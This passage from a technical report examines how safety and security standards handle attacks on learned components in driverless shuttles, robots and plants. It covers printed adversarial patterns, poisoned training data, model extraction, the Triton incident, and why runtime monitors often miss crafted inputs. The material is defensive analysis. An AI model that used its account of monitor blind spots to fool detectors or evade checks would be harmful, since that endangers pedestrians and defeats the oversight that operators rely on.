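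### Clause 8.5: inputs that break software and inputs that mislead a model

Clause 8.5 of TR 5469 divides hostile inputs into two types. The first type breaks the software, as when a malformed image file overflows the driving computer's memory and might let an attacker run their own program. For this type, TR 5469 refers to ordinary security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and IEC 62443, which also apply to AI systems.

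Other inputs, such as the printed pattern, make a model compute the wrong answer while its software runs correctly. The report states that best practice and existing standards for non-AI systems "are not sufficient" for these inputs. It describes the threat as significant, partly because a pattern designed against one model often works on others. Many developers also start from the same public models, so an attacker may not need a copy of the shuttle's own detector.

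The report recommends that engineers estimate how an attack would affect safety before they choose countermeasures, and that they consider who could attack and who would be harmed. Leaving out protection can be appropriate when an attack could harm only the people able to carry it out. That might apply to a machine that only its owner uses, but not to the shuttle, because a passer-by could put up the pattern and the shuttle would hit a pedestrian.

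The countermeasures it describes have mixed records. Developers can train the model on examples of attacks (adversarial training) or clean the input first, but two well-known tools for cleaning input, MagNet and Defense-GAN, have both failed in some scenarios. Combining several models doesn't always help either. An engineer gets a list of methods to try, but no threshold for deciding when the detector is resistant enough.

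Three notes limit the clause further. According to Note 1, the report covers how to achieve functional safety even when someone attacks the AI, but not how to control the malevolent action. Safety engineers can use the report to design a supervision function that takes over when the detector fails, but not to keep an attacker away from the training data. They need a security standard for that, although according to the same clause, existing standards are insufficient for inputs that mislead a model.

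Notes 2 and 3 state that the properties which protect a system from malicious inputs and adversarial attacks "are contradictory" to those that ensure functional safety. Taken literally, this is too strong, because it would mean that no system could have both. Elsewhere the report says only that a high degree of transparency can conflict with security, and the notes are better read as also describing a possible conflict. They give no example, but one of the countermeasures in the same clause does.

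The countermeasure is to resize each image at random before the network processes it, so that an attacker cannot predict exactly what the network will receive. Suppose the detector recognises people up to 30 metres away and the defence shrinks images by up to 10%. In the worst case, a person has to be within 27 metres to appear large enough to be recognised. At 30 km/h the shuttle covers the other 3 metres in 0.36 seconds, so it can detect a person up to that much later than it would without the defence.

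Randomness also makes an accident harder to investigate. Engineers who replay the recorded image may get a different result unless the shuttle also stored the random values. Note 3 leaves such conflicts to higher-level considerations of the system's suitability and gives no method for resolving them.

### Edition 3 of IEC 61508 and the unfinished ISO/IEC TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring these classes into the main functional safety standard. The draft that IEC circulated in February 2025 applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It has no such provision for class III software. Under a note in the draft, engineers can use SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore offer a SIL 3 processor for a class III detector, but the SIL would cover only the processor.

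This wording is not final. In the IEC catalogue entry from November 2026, the scope still includes a clarification on AI by "software technology class", but the entry does not repeat the condition for class II. According to the entry, the related requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. Part 3 of the standard, on software, reached the final-draft stage in June 2026, according to IEC records.

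TS 22440 has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. Experts on AI and on functional safety are writing it together in a joint working group of ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that part 1, the requirements, entered the work programme in May 2024. Voting on a committee draft of part 3, the examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC entry. A technical specification normally has to pass another vote after a committee draft, and no catalogue entry lists any of the three parts as published.

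Edition 3 may appear in early 2027. If it keeps the 2025 condition and part 1 of TS 22440 isn't ready by then, the standard will apply to class II components only together with a document that manufacturers can't yet get.

The new specification may also do little about attacks. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI, the guidance in part 2 includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The abstract of the part 1 requirements in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, does not mention security. This is only weak evidence that part 1 omits security, because DIN's abstract of part 2 does not mention it either. If only part 2 covers security, a manufacturer could meet every requirement without considering an attack with a printed pattern.

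### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for road vehicles

Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in 2024, which adapts two existing standards to AI. It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 for AI that works as built but does not perform well enough. It also applies to some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as a model that optimises an engine's performance.

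ISO/PAS 8800 mainly adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a safety lifecycle, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on data, testing and operation. A manufacturer uses these to build an assurance argument, a structured case that the AI part of a particular vehicle is safe enough. ISO chose this approach because AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document therefore does not specify how often a detector may miss a pedestrian.

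Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025), in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, explain that engineers first develop the system under ISO 26262 and assign safety requirements to its parts, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to any part that uses AI. On the shuttle, the HARA produces the ASIL D goal of braking in time for any person. ISO/PAS 8800 helps engineers turn this goal into requirements for the detector, such as the distance at which it must recognise a child.

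The analysis therefore has to include attacks earlier. If the security team never tells the safety team about printed patterns, the detector may get no requirement covering them, even if the engineers follow ISO/PAS 8800 correctly from then on.

The ISO scope statement for ISO/PAS 8800 names three sources of risk: insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Neither the scope statement nor any heading in the table of contents mentions deliberate attack. The closest heading covers safe operation guidance and preventing misuse in the field. However, Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* reports that the document emphasises robust cybersecurity measures.

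If a printed pattern can fool a detector, the detector has an insufficient output, whether the pattern is accidental or deliberate. Safety engineers can use ISO/PAS 8800 to test for this weakness and limit its effects. But they would normally ask how often such a pattern appears on the road, and although an accidental one may almost never appear, an attacker can put one up on any street.

ISO has marked the document for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a planned ISO 8800 series, one on vocabulary and concepts and one on general requirements. Both cover risk "due to AI errors", so the series, like the current document, deals with risk that starts from errors.

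### Are training data, parameters and behaviour assets?

The shuttle's TARA already lists the detector's trained parameters as an asset. Training data also fit the ISO/SAE 21434 definition of an asset, as Vicky's Page reproduces it, because the definition includes objects that only contribute to value.

Tampering with training data can cause the same collision as altering the model's parameters. But the data usually stay on the developer's computers, which an analysis under ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2021) does not have to include. UN Regulation No. 155 covers back-end servers, though a training computer that never connects to a vehicle is not clearly one.

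The detector's behaviour is harder to cover. Engineers could name "correct detection of pedestrians" as something to protect, and putting up a pattern is a deliberate action, so it can form an attack path. But the usual protections, digital signatures and message authentication codes, do not help because they reveal changes to the parameters or to the image on its way from the camera, and the pattern changes neither.

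Wooderson and colleagues list possible attacks on several AI functions in vehicles. Sign recognition is vulnerable to misleading inputs, and object detection is vulnerable to both misleading inputs and poisoned training data. Models that predict the health of an electric car's battery are vulnerable to poisoning and to model extraction, in which an attacker works out the model's details or parameters. They add that the attacker could use this information to clone or manipulate the system.

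Analysts can easily rate model extraction too low in the TARA. They might give it a severe financial impact and a negligible safety impact because it seems to harm only the manufacturer's business. But an attacker who has the detector's parameters can use a computer to design patterns that fool it and test thousands of them before going near a shuttle. The theft is then the first step on an attack path that ends with a collision, and its rating should reflect that.

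IEC 62443 leaves a similar gap in industrial plants. A model file on a plant computer belongs to a zone, like any other software, and a plant that trains its own models can put the training computers in a zone as well. But a pattern in front of a camera enters through the lens rather than a conduit, so controls on network traffic have no effect on it. The security levels do not help either. A camera in a zone built to SL 4, which is meant to protect against attackers with extensive resources, could still record a pattern held up by a visitor with no special skills.

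Standards for AI security are still in development. Wooderson and colleagues list ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, and a specification from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Both were at an early stage in August 2025. ISO/IEC 27090 could give security engineers a common list of threats to check, but because it is guidance, no one would be required to use it.

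### Rating a flaw that no patch removes

ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack by how easy it is to carry out, which can change overnight for an attack that uses a printed pattern. The table applies the five factors from UL's description to the shuttle, with illustrative entries.

| Factor | The first attacker | Anyone, once the pattern is online |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several weeks | Minutes |
| Expertise | Machine-learning expert | None |
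| Knowledge of the product | The detector's parameters or a similar model | None |
| Equipment | A powerful computer and a printer | A printer |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, on a public street | Unlimited, on a public street |
| Attack feasibility | Medium | High |

If the impact is severe, the risk value rises from 4 to 5, as it does when a tool for opening the diagnostic socket appears online. The manufacturer could lower the socket's rating again with new software that rejects the tool. It could also train the detector on pictures that contain the pattern. This may stop that pattern, but others that fool the detector probably remain, and the next one to appear online would return the feasibility to "high".

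ISO/SAE 21434 requires the company to manage the vulnerability until the risk is no longer unreasonable. If the company cannot make the attack much harder, it has to make the consequences less serious, for example by preventing the camera from cancelling a radar stop. A pattern would then cause a collision only if the radar brake was also out of order, as it is one time in 1,000 in the earlier example.

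With this change, the radar unit would again stop the shuttle for manhole covers, which could throw standing passengers. Only the safety engineers can judge whether that is acceptable. A security rating for a flaw in a learned component may therefore lead to a change in the safety design instead of a software update. Neither ISO/SAE 21434 nor ISO/PAS 8800 specifies how much remaining risk is acceptable.

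### The gaps by attack route

The table covers the attacks described so far. "Missing" means that the standards discussed here don't specifically require a measure, although a careful company may take it anyway.

| Attack route | Safety standard | Security standard | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed input that crashes the software | IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 cover the software's quality | IEC 62443 and ISO/SAE 21434 apply | Nothing specific to AI |
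| Altered parameters after release | ISO 26262 covers the dangerous behaviour but not the attacker | ISO/SAE 21434 applies, and signatures help | A deadline for telling the safety team |
| Printed pattern or false laser echoes | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover the weakness as an insufficiency | ISO/SAE 21434 can rate the attack | A measure of sufficient resistance, and a treatment when no patch works |
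| Poisoned training data | ISO/PAS 8800 covers data quality | ISO/SAE 21434 leaves outside systems optional | Evidence that nobody tampered with the data |
| Stolen parameters | None | ISO/SAE 21434 covers theft from the vehicle | A link between the theft and later attacks on people |
| Deceptive sign or spoken instruction to a robot | IEC 61508 has no accepted route if the model is class III | IEC 62443 controls network access, which the attacker does not need | A rule for which instructions a model must ignore |

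Poisoned data can defeat even careful safety work. If an attacker added 100 harmful images to a training set of a million (0.01%), the set could still meet all four criteria in TR 5469, because they cover whether the right scenarios are present but not whether someone has tampered with the data.

### The Dutch and Japanese proposals

Two proposals submitted to the UN groups that write vehicle regulations address parts of this problem. Summaries of both are on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these groups' documents.

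On 22 October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system for manufacturers, in addition to the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would regulate how a company handles data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in operation, but would set no technical requirements for the AI itself. The Netherlands wants to avoid AI test procedures for individual products and a new approval for every model update.

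This approach suits poisoning well, because an auditor can check who may add training data and whether the company records where the data came from. It works less well for printed patterns, because a manufacturer with excellent processes can still produce a detector that a pattern fools, and without product tests the approval authority may not find out. Dropping re-approval would let a company deliver an improved detector sooner after an attack, but the authority would have to trust the company's evidence that the new version isn't worse in other situations.

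Japan's proposal, dated 2 October 2026, concerns end-to-end driving, in which one model handles the whole driving task. Japan sees advantages, such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It is also concerned that people have little insight into how the model decides, that the model's behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

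All three concerns matter for attacks too. With a separate detector, engineers can at least set a requirement for recognising pedestrians and check the detector's output after a crash. An end-to-end model may have no such output, so an attack that used a pattern to make the car drive on could be very hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. Japan suggests that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the regulations, including UN Regulation No. 185 on the approval of automated driving systems. It does not propose specific rules yet.

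### Can the model stay outside the safety function?

One objection to this new work is that existing standards are enough if engineers keep learned components out of safety functions. TR 5469 largely supports this. At usage level D, even a class III model is acceptable under existing standards, because the safety function works without it.

The argument is strongest for process plants, where a separate shutdown system can still cut the heat if someone feeds misleading inputs to the neural network that controls a reactor. Engineers can calculate the shutdown system's SIL in the usual way, without proving anything about the network's behaviour.

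However, level D does not cover a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. TR 5469 gives such a technique as an example of level C, and for class III it offers no more help at level C than at level A1. If the engineers designed the shutdown for at most one demand a year and an attacker makes the network overheat the reactor every week, the low-demand calculation no longer applies. The engineers can avoid this by designing the shutdown for frequent demands from the start. They also have to make sure an intruder who controls the network's computer cannot reach the shutdown system.

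Vehicles are more difficult because the hazard is hard to recognise. A temperature limit is a single number, but no simple sensor measures whether the object ahead is a person. At 30 km/h, the shuttle's designers could prevent the camera from cancelling radar stops and accept some unnecessary stops. A car at 120 km/h that braked hard for every doubtful radar echo would endanger the traffic behind it, so its designers have a strong reason to let a learned component select which echoes the car should brake for.

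## How can a running system tell an attack from a fault or a model error?

In June and August 2017, attackers caused two emergency shutdowns at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineers treated the first as an equipment fault, and the attackers stayed in the plant's network until the second shutdown led to their discovery. Their malware, known as Triton or Trisis, targeted Schneider Electric safety controllers. If these controllers had included a learned component, the engineers would also have had to consider a model error.

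### The two Triton shutdowns

The first shutdown came on a Saturday evening in June, when few staff were on site. A safety controller took part of the plant offline although everything seemed to be working normally, according to E&E News, which names the plant as Petro Rabigh on the Red Sea. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reported that an inquiry concluded the controller had malfunctioned, and the plant restarted. Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who investigated the second shutdown, later said that the inquiry had covered mechanical and engineering causes but not cybersecurity.

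Accounts of that inquiry differ. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Gutmanis says that Schneider took logs and diagnostics from the controller and treated the problem as mechanical. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. According to Schneider, the plant removed the main processors, which lost their memory contents without power, and sent them to a Schneider laboratory in California. The laboratory could check only whether the controller still performed its safety function, found no fault and returned the parts.

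That result left the shutdown unexplained. A controller that trips for no physical reason and then passes its tests may have an intermittent fault, or it may have run an attacker's code.

The second shutdown came on 4 August according to E&E News, or 7 August according to Dark Reading. This time the malware had reached six controllers, and the plant suspected an attack. Investigators looked beyond the controllers and found remote sessions from the office network to the engineering workstations. They also found traces of a password-stealing tool, which the plant's antivirus software had flagged. Gutmanis then discovered the attack tools on a workstation. The controllers protected equipment including the plant's burners, and Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide.

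The attackers probably did not intend either shutdown. FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, which the controllers detected and responded to by putting the plant in a safe state. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment that also attributes both shutdowns to a fault caused by Triton. The safety function therefore worked, but it did not identify the cause for the engineers. Without the bugs, they might have had no shutdown to investigate.

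### What each kind of signal misses

The Triton investigators needed evidence from both the safety controllers and the computer network. A machine with a learned component can also have runtime monitors, separate parts that check the component's inputs, outputs or internal state while it runs.

| Signal | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety diagnostics | Whether processors agree, memory is intact and sensor values are plausible | Falsified values that are consistent, and model errors on working hardware |
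| Network intrusion detection | Unusual connections and messages | A printed pattern, or a false command from an authorised computer |
| Host intrusion detection | Logins, new programs and changed files on a computer | A printed pattern, or malware on a device without such software |
| Input monitor | Whether the input resembles the training data | Small, deliberate changes to an ordinary input |
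| Output monitor | Whether the output stays within limits or agrees with a second model | A wrong output that is plausible |
| Internal-state monitor | The network's activations or its confidence | A confident mistake |

An alarm from any of these does not identify the cause. A loose connector can corrupt messages in a way that looks like tampering, and a dirty lens can produce images unlike any in the training data.

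Clause 10.2.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, describes three types of monitor. One of them, the input monitor, checks for out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the training data. Simple limits on properties such as brightness and contrast are unlikely to be enough, because an image can be normal in both and still show a scene that the training set lacked.

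An output monitor can catch errors regardless of what the input looked like. On the driverless shuttle, it might raise an alarm if a detected pedestrian vanished between two camera frames. The alarm has to come while the shuttle can still reach a safe state. The shuttle needs about 7 metres to stop from 30 km/h, so an alarm when the person is 5 metres away is too late to prevent a collision.

Internal-state monitors often use the model's confidence, which engineers must first calibrate so that detections reported with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence, and that a small change to the input can cause this. A monitor can also be a learned component, but engineers then have to consider how independent it is from the model it checks, because both may fail on the same inputs if they were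 trained on the same images.

A crafted input may therefore trigger no alarm. Suppose a printed pattern hides a pedestrian from the shuttle's camera. The image looks ordinary, the detector often outputs "empty road", and its confidence is high. The hardware works and nobody has logged in. The only sign of a problem is that the radar detects an obstacle, but in the shuttle's original design the camera can cancel the radar's stop.

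### How well monitors perform in recent tests

Two tests from 2026 give figures for detection and false alarms. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitored a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The monitor summarises the detector's internal activations over several frames and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attack detectors in a driving simulator, using attacks that blurred the camera images, added ghost objects or imitated electromagnetic interference.

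| Test | Share detected | False alarms on normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues: frames with a missed road user | 50% | 24% |
| The same monitor, set to be more sensitive | 95% | 76% |
| Sahu and colleagues, image-sharpness method: blur | 100% | About 10% |
| The same method: ghost objects | 0% | About 10% |
| Sahu and colleagues, trained detector: all three attacks | 100% | 0% |

Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor is hard to use at high sensitivity. The lidar detector missed a road user in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. To catch 95% of those misses, the monitor would raise an alarm in nearly four of every five test frames, and only about 18% of those alarms would be correct. Yatbaz and colleagues evaluate it as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a standalone safety measure.

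In the same test, the detector's own confidence predicted bad frames less well than guessing. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random bad frame a higher risk score than a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The new monitor scored 0.704, while a monitor that treated low confidence as a warning scored 0.436. Frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually gets a high confidence score.

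The perfect result in the simulator calls for more caution. Sahu and colleagues tested their detector on the same three kinds of attack they had trained it on, and they assumed that attackers did not know about it. The test also included only 1,780 normal samples. Even if these were independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17% at 95% confidence, which is about two false alarms a minute at 20 images a second.

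Unusual data also does not always lead to wrong outputs. For example, a detector can handle an unfamiliar street well. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats the novelty of a model's internal state as separate from the probability of failure, because some states that lead to failure may be common in the training data.

Realistic test data are also scarce. Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, looked for unusual behaviour in a vehicle's list of tracked objects. They knew of no public driving dataset with labelled anomalies of this kind, so they added artificial ones to the nuScenes recordings. A monitor that detects these may still miss real anomalies.

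### Why fewer false alarms mean a longer delay

Many monitors wait for several suspicious samples before raising an alarm. A standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running score S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(g(xₜ)/f(xₜ)))

Here f(xₜ) is the probability of the latest sample under normal conditions, and g(xₜ) is its probability after the change the monitor is designed to detect. A sample that is more probable after the change than under normal conditions raises the score S, and the alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. The average time between false alarms grows roughly as eʰ, while the detection delay grows in proportion to h.

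Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore means raising h by ln 10, or about 2.3. If each sample after the change adds 0.5 to the score on average, the monitor needs four to five more samples to reach h. At ten samples a second, those take almost half a second of the shuttle's 1.5-second limit. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes the same trade-off for monitors that compare road users' predicted and actual paths.

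The formula also requires engineers to know what the change will look like, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the average detection delay rose from 8.2 steps when the kind of change was known to 12.4 when it was not, while the false-alarm rate stayed stable. If each step took a tenth of a second, the longer delay would leave the shuttle about a quarter of a second to react.

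Computing time is a smaller problem. The final stage of Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and Sahu and colleagues' detector takes 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor. But a fast monitor can be inaccurate. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compared monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches its written reasoning. A rule-based monitor took 2.1 milliseconds but had the lowest F1 score, 0.38 out of 1. F1 combines the share of problems found with the share of alarms that are correct.

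For robots that handle objects, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes measuring the average time of the first alarm across failed attempts. This average can hide the cases that matter most. For example, the alarm might come well before a robot arm hits something in nine attempts, but just after in the tenth. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, concludes that before choosing a detector, engineers must decide whether overall ranking, false alarms or delay matters most.

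### Why most attack alarms are false

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has 1,000 unexplained stops, of which 2 are attacks, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the other stops. On average, it would flag about 2 attacks and 20 other stops.

| | Attack | Fault or model error | Total |
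|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1.9 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| No alarm | 0.1 | 978.0 | 978.1 |

Only 1.9 of the 21.9 alarms, or about 9%, are real. To make half of them real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.19%. The share of real alarms also depends on how common attacks are. If a tool for attacking the shuttle appeared online and 100 of the 1,000 stops were attacks, about 84% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A fixed rule such as "ignore single alarms" would then dismiss mostly real alarms.

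A second, independent check helps a great deal. If it has the same error rates and staff count only stops that both checks flag, about 1.8 real alarms and 0.4 false ones remain, so 82% are real. However, if the second check searches the network logs for intrusions, this procedure would dismiss every attack that uses a printed pattern, because the pattern leaves no trace in the logs. Although a clean log is good evidence against a break-in, it does little to rule out a misleading input.

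### Combining physical measurements with computer logs

*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an anomaly detector reports that something is abnormal without identifying the cause. The paper studies software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small energy sources. Faults in these systems can also be hard to recognise. In weak sunlight, for example, a short circuit in a solar array may carry too little current to melt the fuse.

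Companies in this industry already have analysts compare physical measurements with computer logs by hand, which takes a lot of time. Ahsan and colleagues automate part of the work:

1. They start from the measurement named in the incident report and find the program variable that holds it.
2. They trace the variable back to where its value came from, and forward to the commands that it influenced.
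3. They compare the recorded events along this path with patterns typical of different faults and attacks.

On the shuttle, engineers could trace an image from the camera through the detector to the brake command. If the image that reached the detector differs from the one the camera recorded, something altered it on the way. Ahsan and colleagues tried their method on five case studies, including one on how the method can identify the wrong cause. Five cases are enough to show that the method is feasible, but too few to estimate an error rate.

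In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) place one detector beside the controller and another beside the plant. Faults and falsified data affect the two detectors differently, so comparing their outputs can tell a fault from an attack. They prove this mathematically for their model and test it in simulation.

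Both methods look for data that someone has falsified inside the system, so neither would reveal a printed pattern.

Vehicles often lack even the combined records. In *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring*, Grimm (2026) writes that related work concentrates on networks and leaves analysts with isolated alerts. The thesis proposes linking these alerts to the vehicle's software version, its known risks and what it was doing at the time. It describes interpreting failures, security problems and inadequate performance in a shared context as "currently underexplored".

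### Act on the hazard first and classify the cause later

Because detectors are slow or unreliable at identifying causes, a practical rule is to respond to the hazard at once and investigate the cause afterwards. The shuttle should brake for a person whether the camera is broken, the model is wrong or someone has put up an adversarial pattern. Triton supports responding first, because the controllers put the plant in a safe state long before anyone knew about the malware.

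The rule is limited when the response depends on something the attacker may control, such as the driving computer. Engineers cannot count on knowing the cause in time, so they have to choose a fallback that works for every plausible cause.

"Later" also has to mean before the plant or vehicle returns to normal operation. Petro Rabigh restarted in June with the attackers still inside its network. According to Gutmanis, they ran programs there several times before the August shutdown. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that US prosecutors allege the attackers used this period to install software to collect passwords and then an updated version of Triton, which spread to other controllers within hours.

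Ruling out an attack in June gave the attackers time to improve their malware, and the plant had a second outage of about a week. Other companies also lost time, because nobody could warn them about an attack that had been ruled out. After investigators had identified the malware, FireEye, the security firm Petro Rabigh hired, found the same group at a second critical facility. It urged others to search their networks for the signs it had published.

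Treating every unexplained stop as a confirmed attack would also be a mistake, since 998 of the 1,000 stops in the example have another cause. A sensible middle course is to record the cause as "unknown" until there is positive evidence for one. "No hardware fault found" should lead to a security check, and "no intrusion found" should lead to a check of the model's inputs. It has to be clear beforehand who carries out these checks and who may approve a restart.

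### What to record, and how a restart can erase it

Investigators can classify a stop afterwards only if the machine kept the right data. The table applies this to the shuttle.

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Raw camera, lidar and radar data | Whether a person, a pattern or a false echo was in front of the sensors |
| Model version and hash | Whether the detector was the approved one |
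| Model outputs and monitor scores | What the detector reported, and which monitors raised an alarm |
| Network messages, logins and update history | Whether someone entered the system or sent false commands |
| Safety diagnostics and controller memory | Whether hardware failed or unknown code was running |
| Speed, steering, and brake commands and responses | Whether the shuttle did what its computer commanded |

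All these records need a common clock. If the network log is two seconds off, a false brake message may appear to come after the stop it caused.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. A matching hash rules out a swapped model file, but not poisoned training data. According to the FBI, the Triton malware modified the controllers' firmware in memory, so hashing only a stored copy could miss such a change.

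Engineers can replay the event by running the approved model on the recorded sensor data. If the detector makes the same mistake, the cause is probably in the scene or the model, and they can look for a pattern in the image. If it now finds the pedestrian, something on the shuttle was different, such as a hardware fault, altered parameters or a late message. The replay needs the original images because compression can remove the small changes that misled the model. One uncompressed high-definition camera at 20 images a second produces about 3.7 gigabytes in 30 seconds, so a shuttle could continuously overwrite old images and permanently save the last half-minute when it stops or crashes.

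Restarting a machine is often the quickest way to get it working again, but it can destroy evidence of an attack. It clears the working memory and may reload clean software, so malware that existed only in memory disappears. The machine then passes its tests, which makes the problem look like a temporary fault. In Schneider's account of the June shutdown, disconnecting the processors from power cleared their memory, and the laboratory could no longer tell whether there had been an attack.

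Engineers can reduce this conflict by designing the safe state so that it cuts power to the motors but not to the recorder or the computer's memory. Staff can then copy the memory before they restart anything. However, an intruder who still has access can delete files while the computer is on. At Petro Rabigh, the attackers removed traces of Triton from the engineering workstations once they realised investigators had noticed them.

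Disconnecting the network stops remote deletion, but the investigators there also feared hidden programs that would activate when the attackers lost their connection. The safest record is therefore one that the machine has already copied, while running, to a separate device that accepts new entries but does not let the machine change old ones.

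## What fallback modes do vehicles, robots and plants use?

Engineers choose a fallback in advance because it often has to start before anyone knows the cause of the problem. The choice depends mostly on what the machine will be doing when the problem occurs. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, while a car halfway round a bend needs working steering until it stops.

### From reduced speed to no power

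The table orders the modes by how much of the machine keeps working.

| Mode | Vehicle | Robot or machine | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with restrictions | Lower speed, fewer permitted routes | Slower movement near people | Reduced output, no outside network connections |
| Hand over to a person | The driver takes the wheel | An operator moves the arm with a handheld control | Operators set valves and heaters themselves |
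| Controlled stop | Brakes in its lane or pulls over | Brakes under power, then holds still or switches off | Shuts down step by step |
| Immediate removal of power | Only once it is standing still | Motors lose power and mechanical brakes clamp | Springs close the fuel valves |

Restricting operation mainly gives the system more time to react. When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, the driverless shuttle could slow from 30 to 15 km/h, which cuts its braking distance at 5 m/s² from 7 metres to less than 2. If someone steps out 20 metres ahead, the shuttle then has 4.4 seconds to detect the person instead of about 1.5. Passengers keep moving, so a false alarm disrupts their journey little. But a lower speed does not help if the detector never recognises the person, or if an intruder controls the computer that sets the speed.

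Modes further down the table rely on fewer parts. A handover requires an alert person and accurate displays, and a controlled stop requires brakes and often steering. Removing power may require only a spring, so it still works when engineers can no longer trust any of the software. Many machines use several modes in turn, for example slowing down, requesting help and stopping if no help comes.

### Why a moving car needs some functions to survive

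A fail-safe system reaches a safe state when it fails and stays there without further action. For example, electricity holds a spring-loaded gas valve open, so the spring closes the valve if a wire breaks. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, at least until the machine has reached a safe state.

A moving car has to be partly fail-operational. A car 1.9 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. If its steering locks straight ahead at 20 m/s (72 km/h) at the start of a bend of 200-metre radius, it leaves the lane after about 18 metres, or 0.9 seconds. Stopping takes several seconds, so the steering, brakes and some means of following the lane must keep working after the failure.

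Carmakers can provide this backup with a second power supply, a second brake controller and a steering motor with two sets of windings. The backup only has to work until the vehicle has stopped, so it can be much simpler than the system it replaces and does not need to plan a route or overtake.

### The safe set: how much distance a stop needs

Engineers can describe when a stop is still possible with a single number:

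h = d − v·t − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to a stationary obstacle, v the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the braking deceleration. The car covers v·t metres during the delay and v²/(2a) metres while braking. The safe set consists of all combinations with h ≥ 0, where the car can still stop in time. Once h is negative, braking at rate a no longer prevents a collision.

At 20 m/s and 4 m/s², braking takes 20/4 = 5 seconds and 20²/(2·4) = 50 metres. Each second of delay adds 20 metres.

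| Delay before braking | Distance needed | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 5 s |
| 0.5 s | 60 m | 5.5 s |
| 1 s | 70 m | 6 s |
| 2 s | 90 m | 7 s |

The same formula gives the highest safe speed for a vehicle with a slow monitor. If the sensors are reliable only up to 50 metres and the delay is 1 second, that speed is 16.4 m/s (59 km/h) instead of 72 km/h. Engineers can therefore calculate how much a security measure that adds delay lowers the safe speed.

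The result depends heavily on the deceleration, a. From 20 m/s, a hard emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres, but a stop on ice that allows only 1 m/s² takes 200. The formula also assumes that d is correct. If a printed pattern hides a pedestrian from the detector, the calculated h is large even though the real margin is negative, so d should come from a sensor that doesn't share the detector's weakness.

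### Handover and the minimal risk manoeuvre of UN Regulation No. 157

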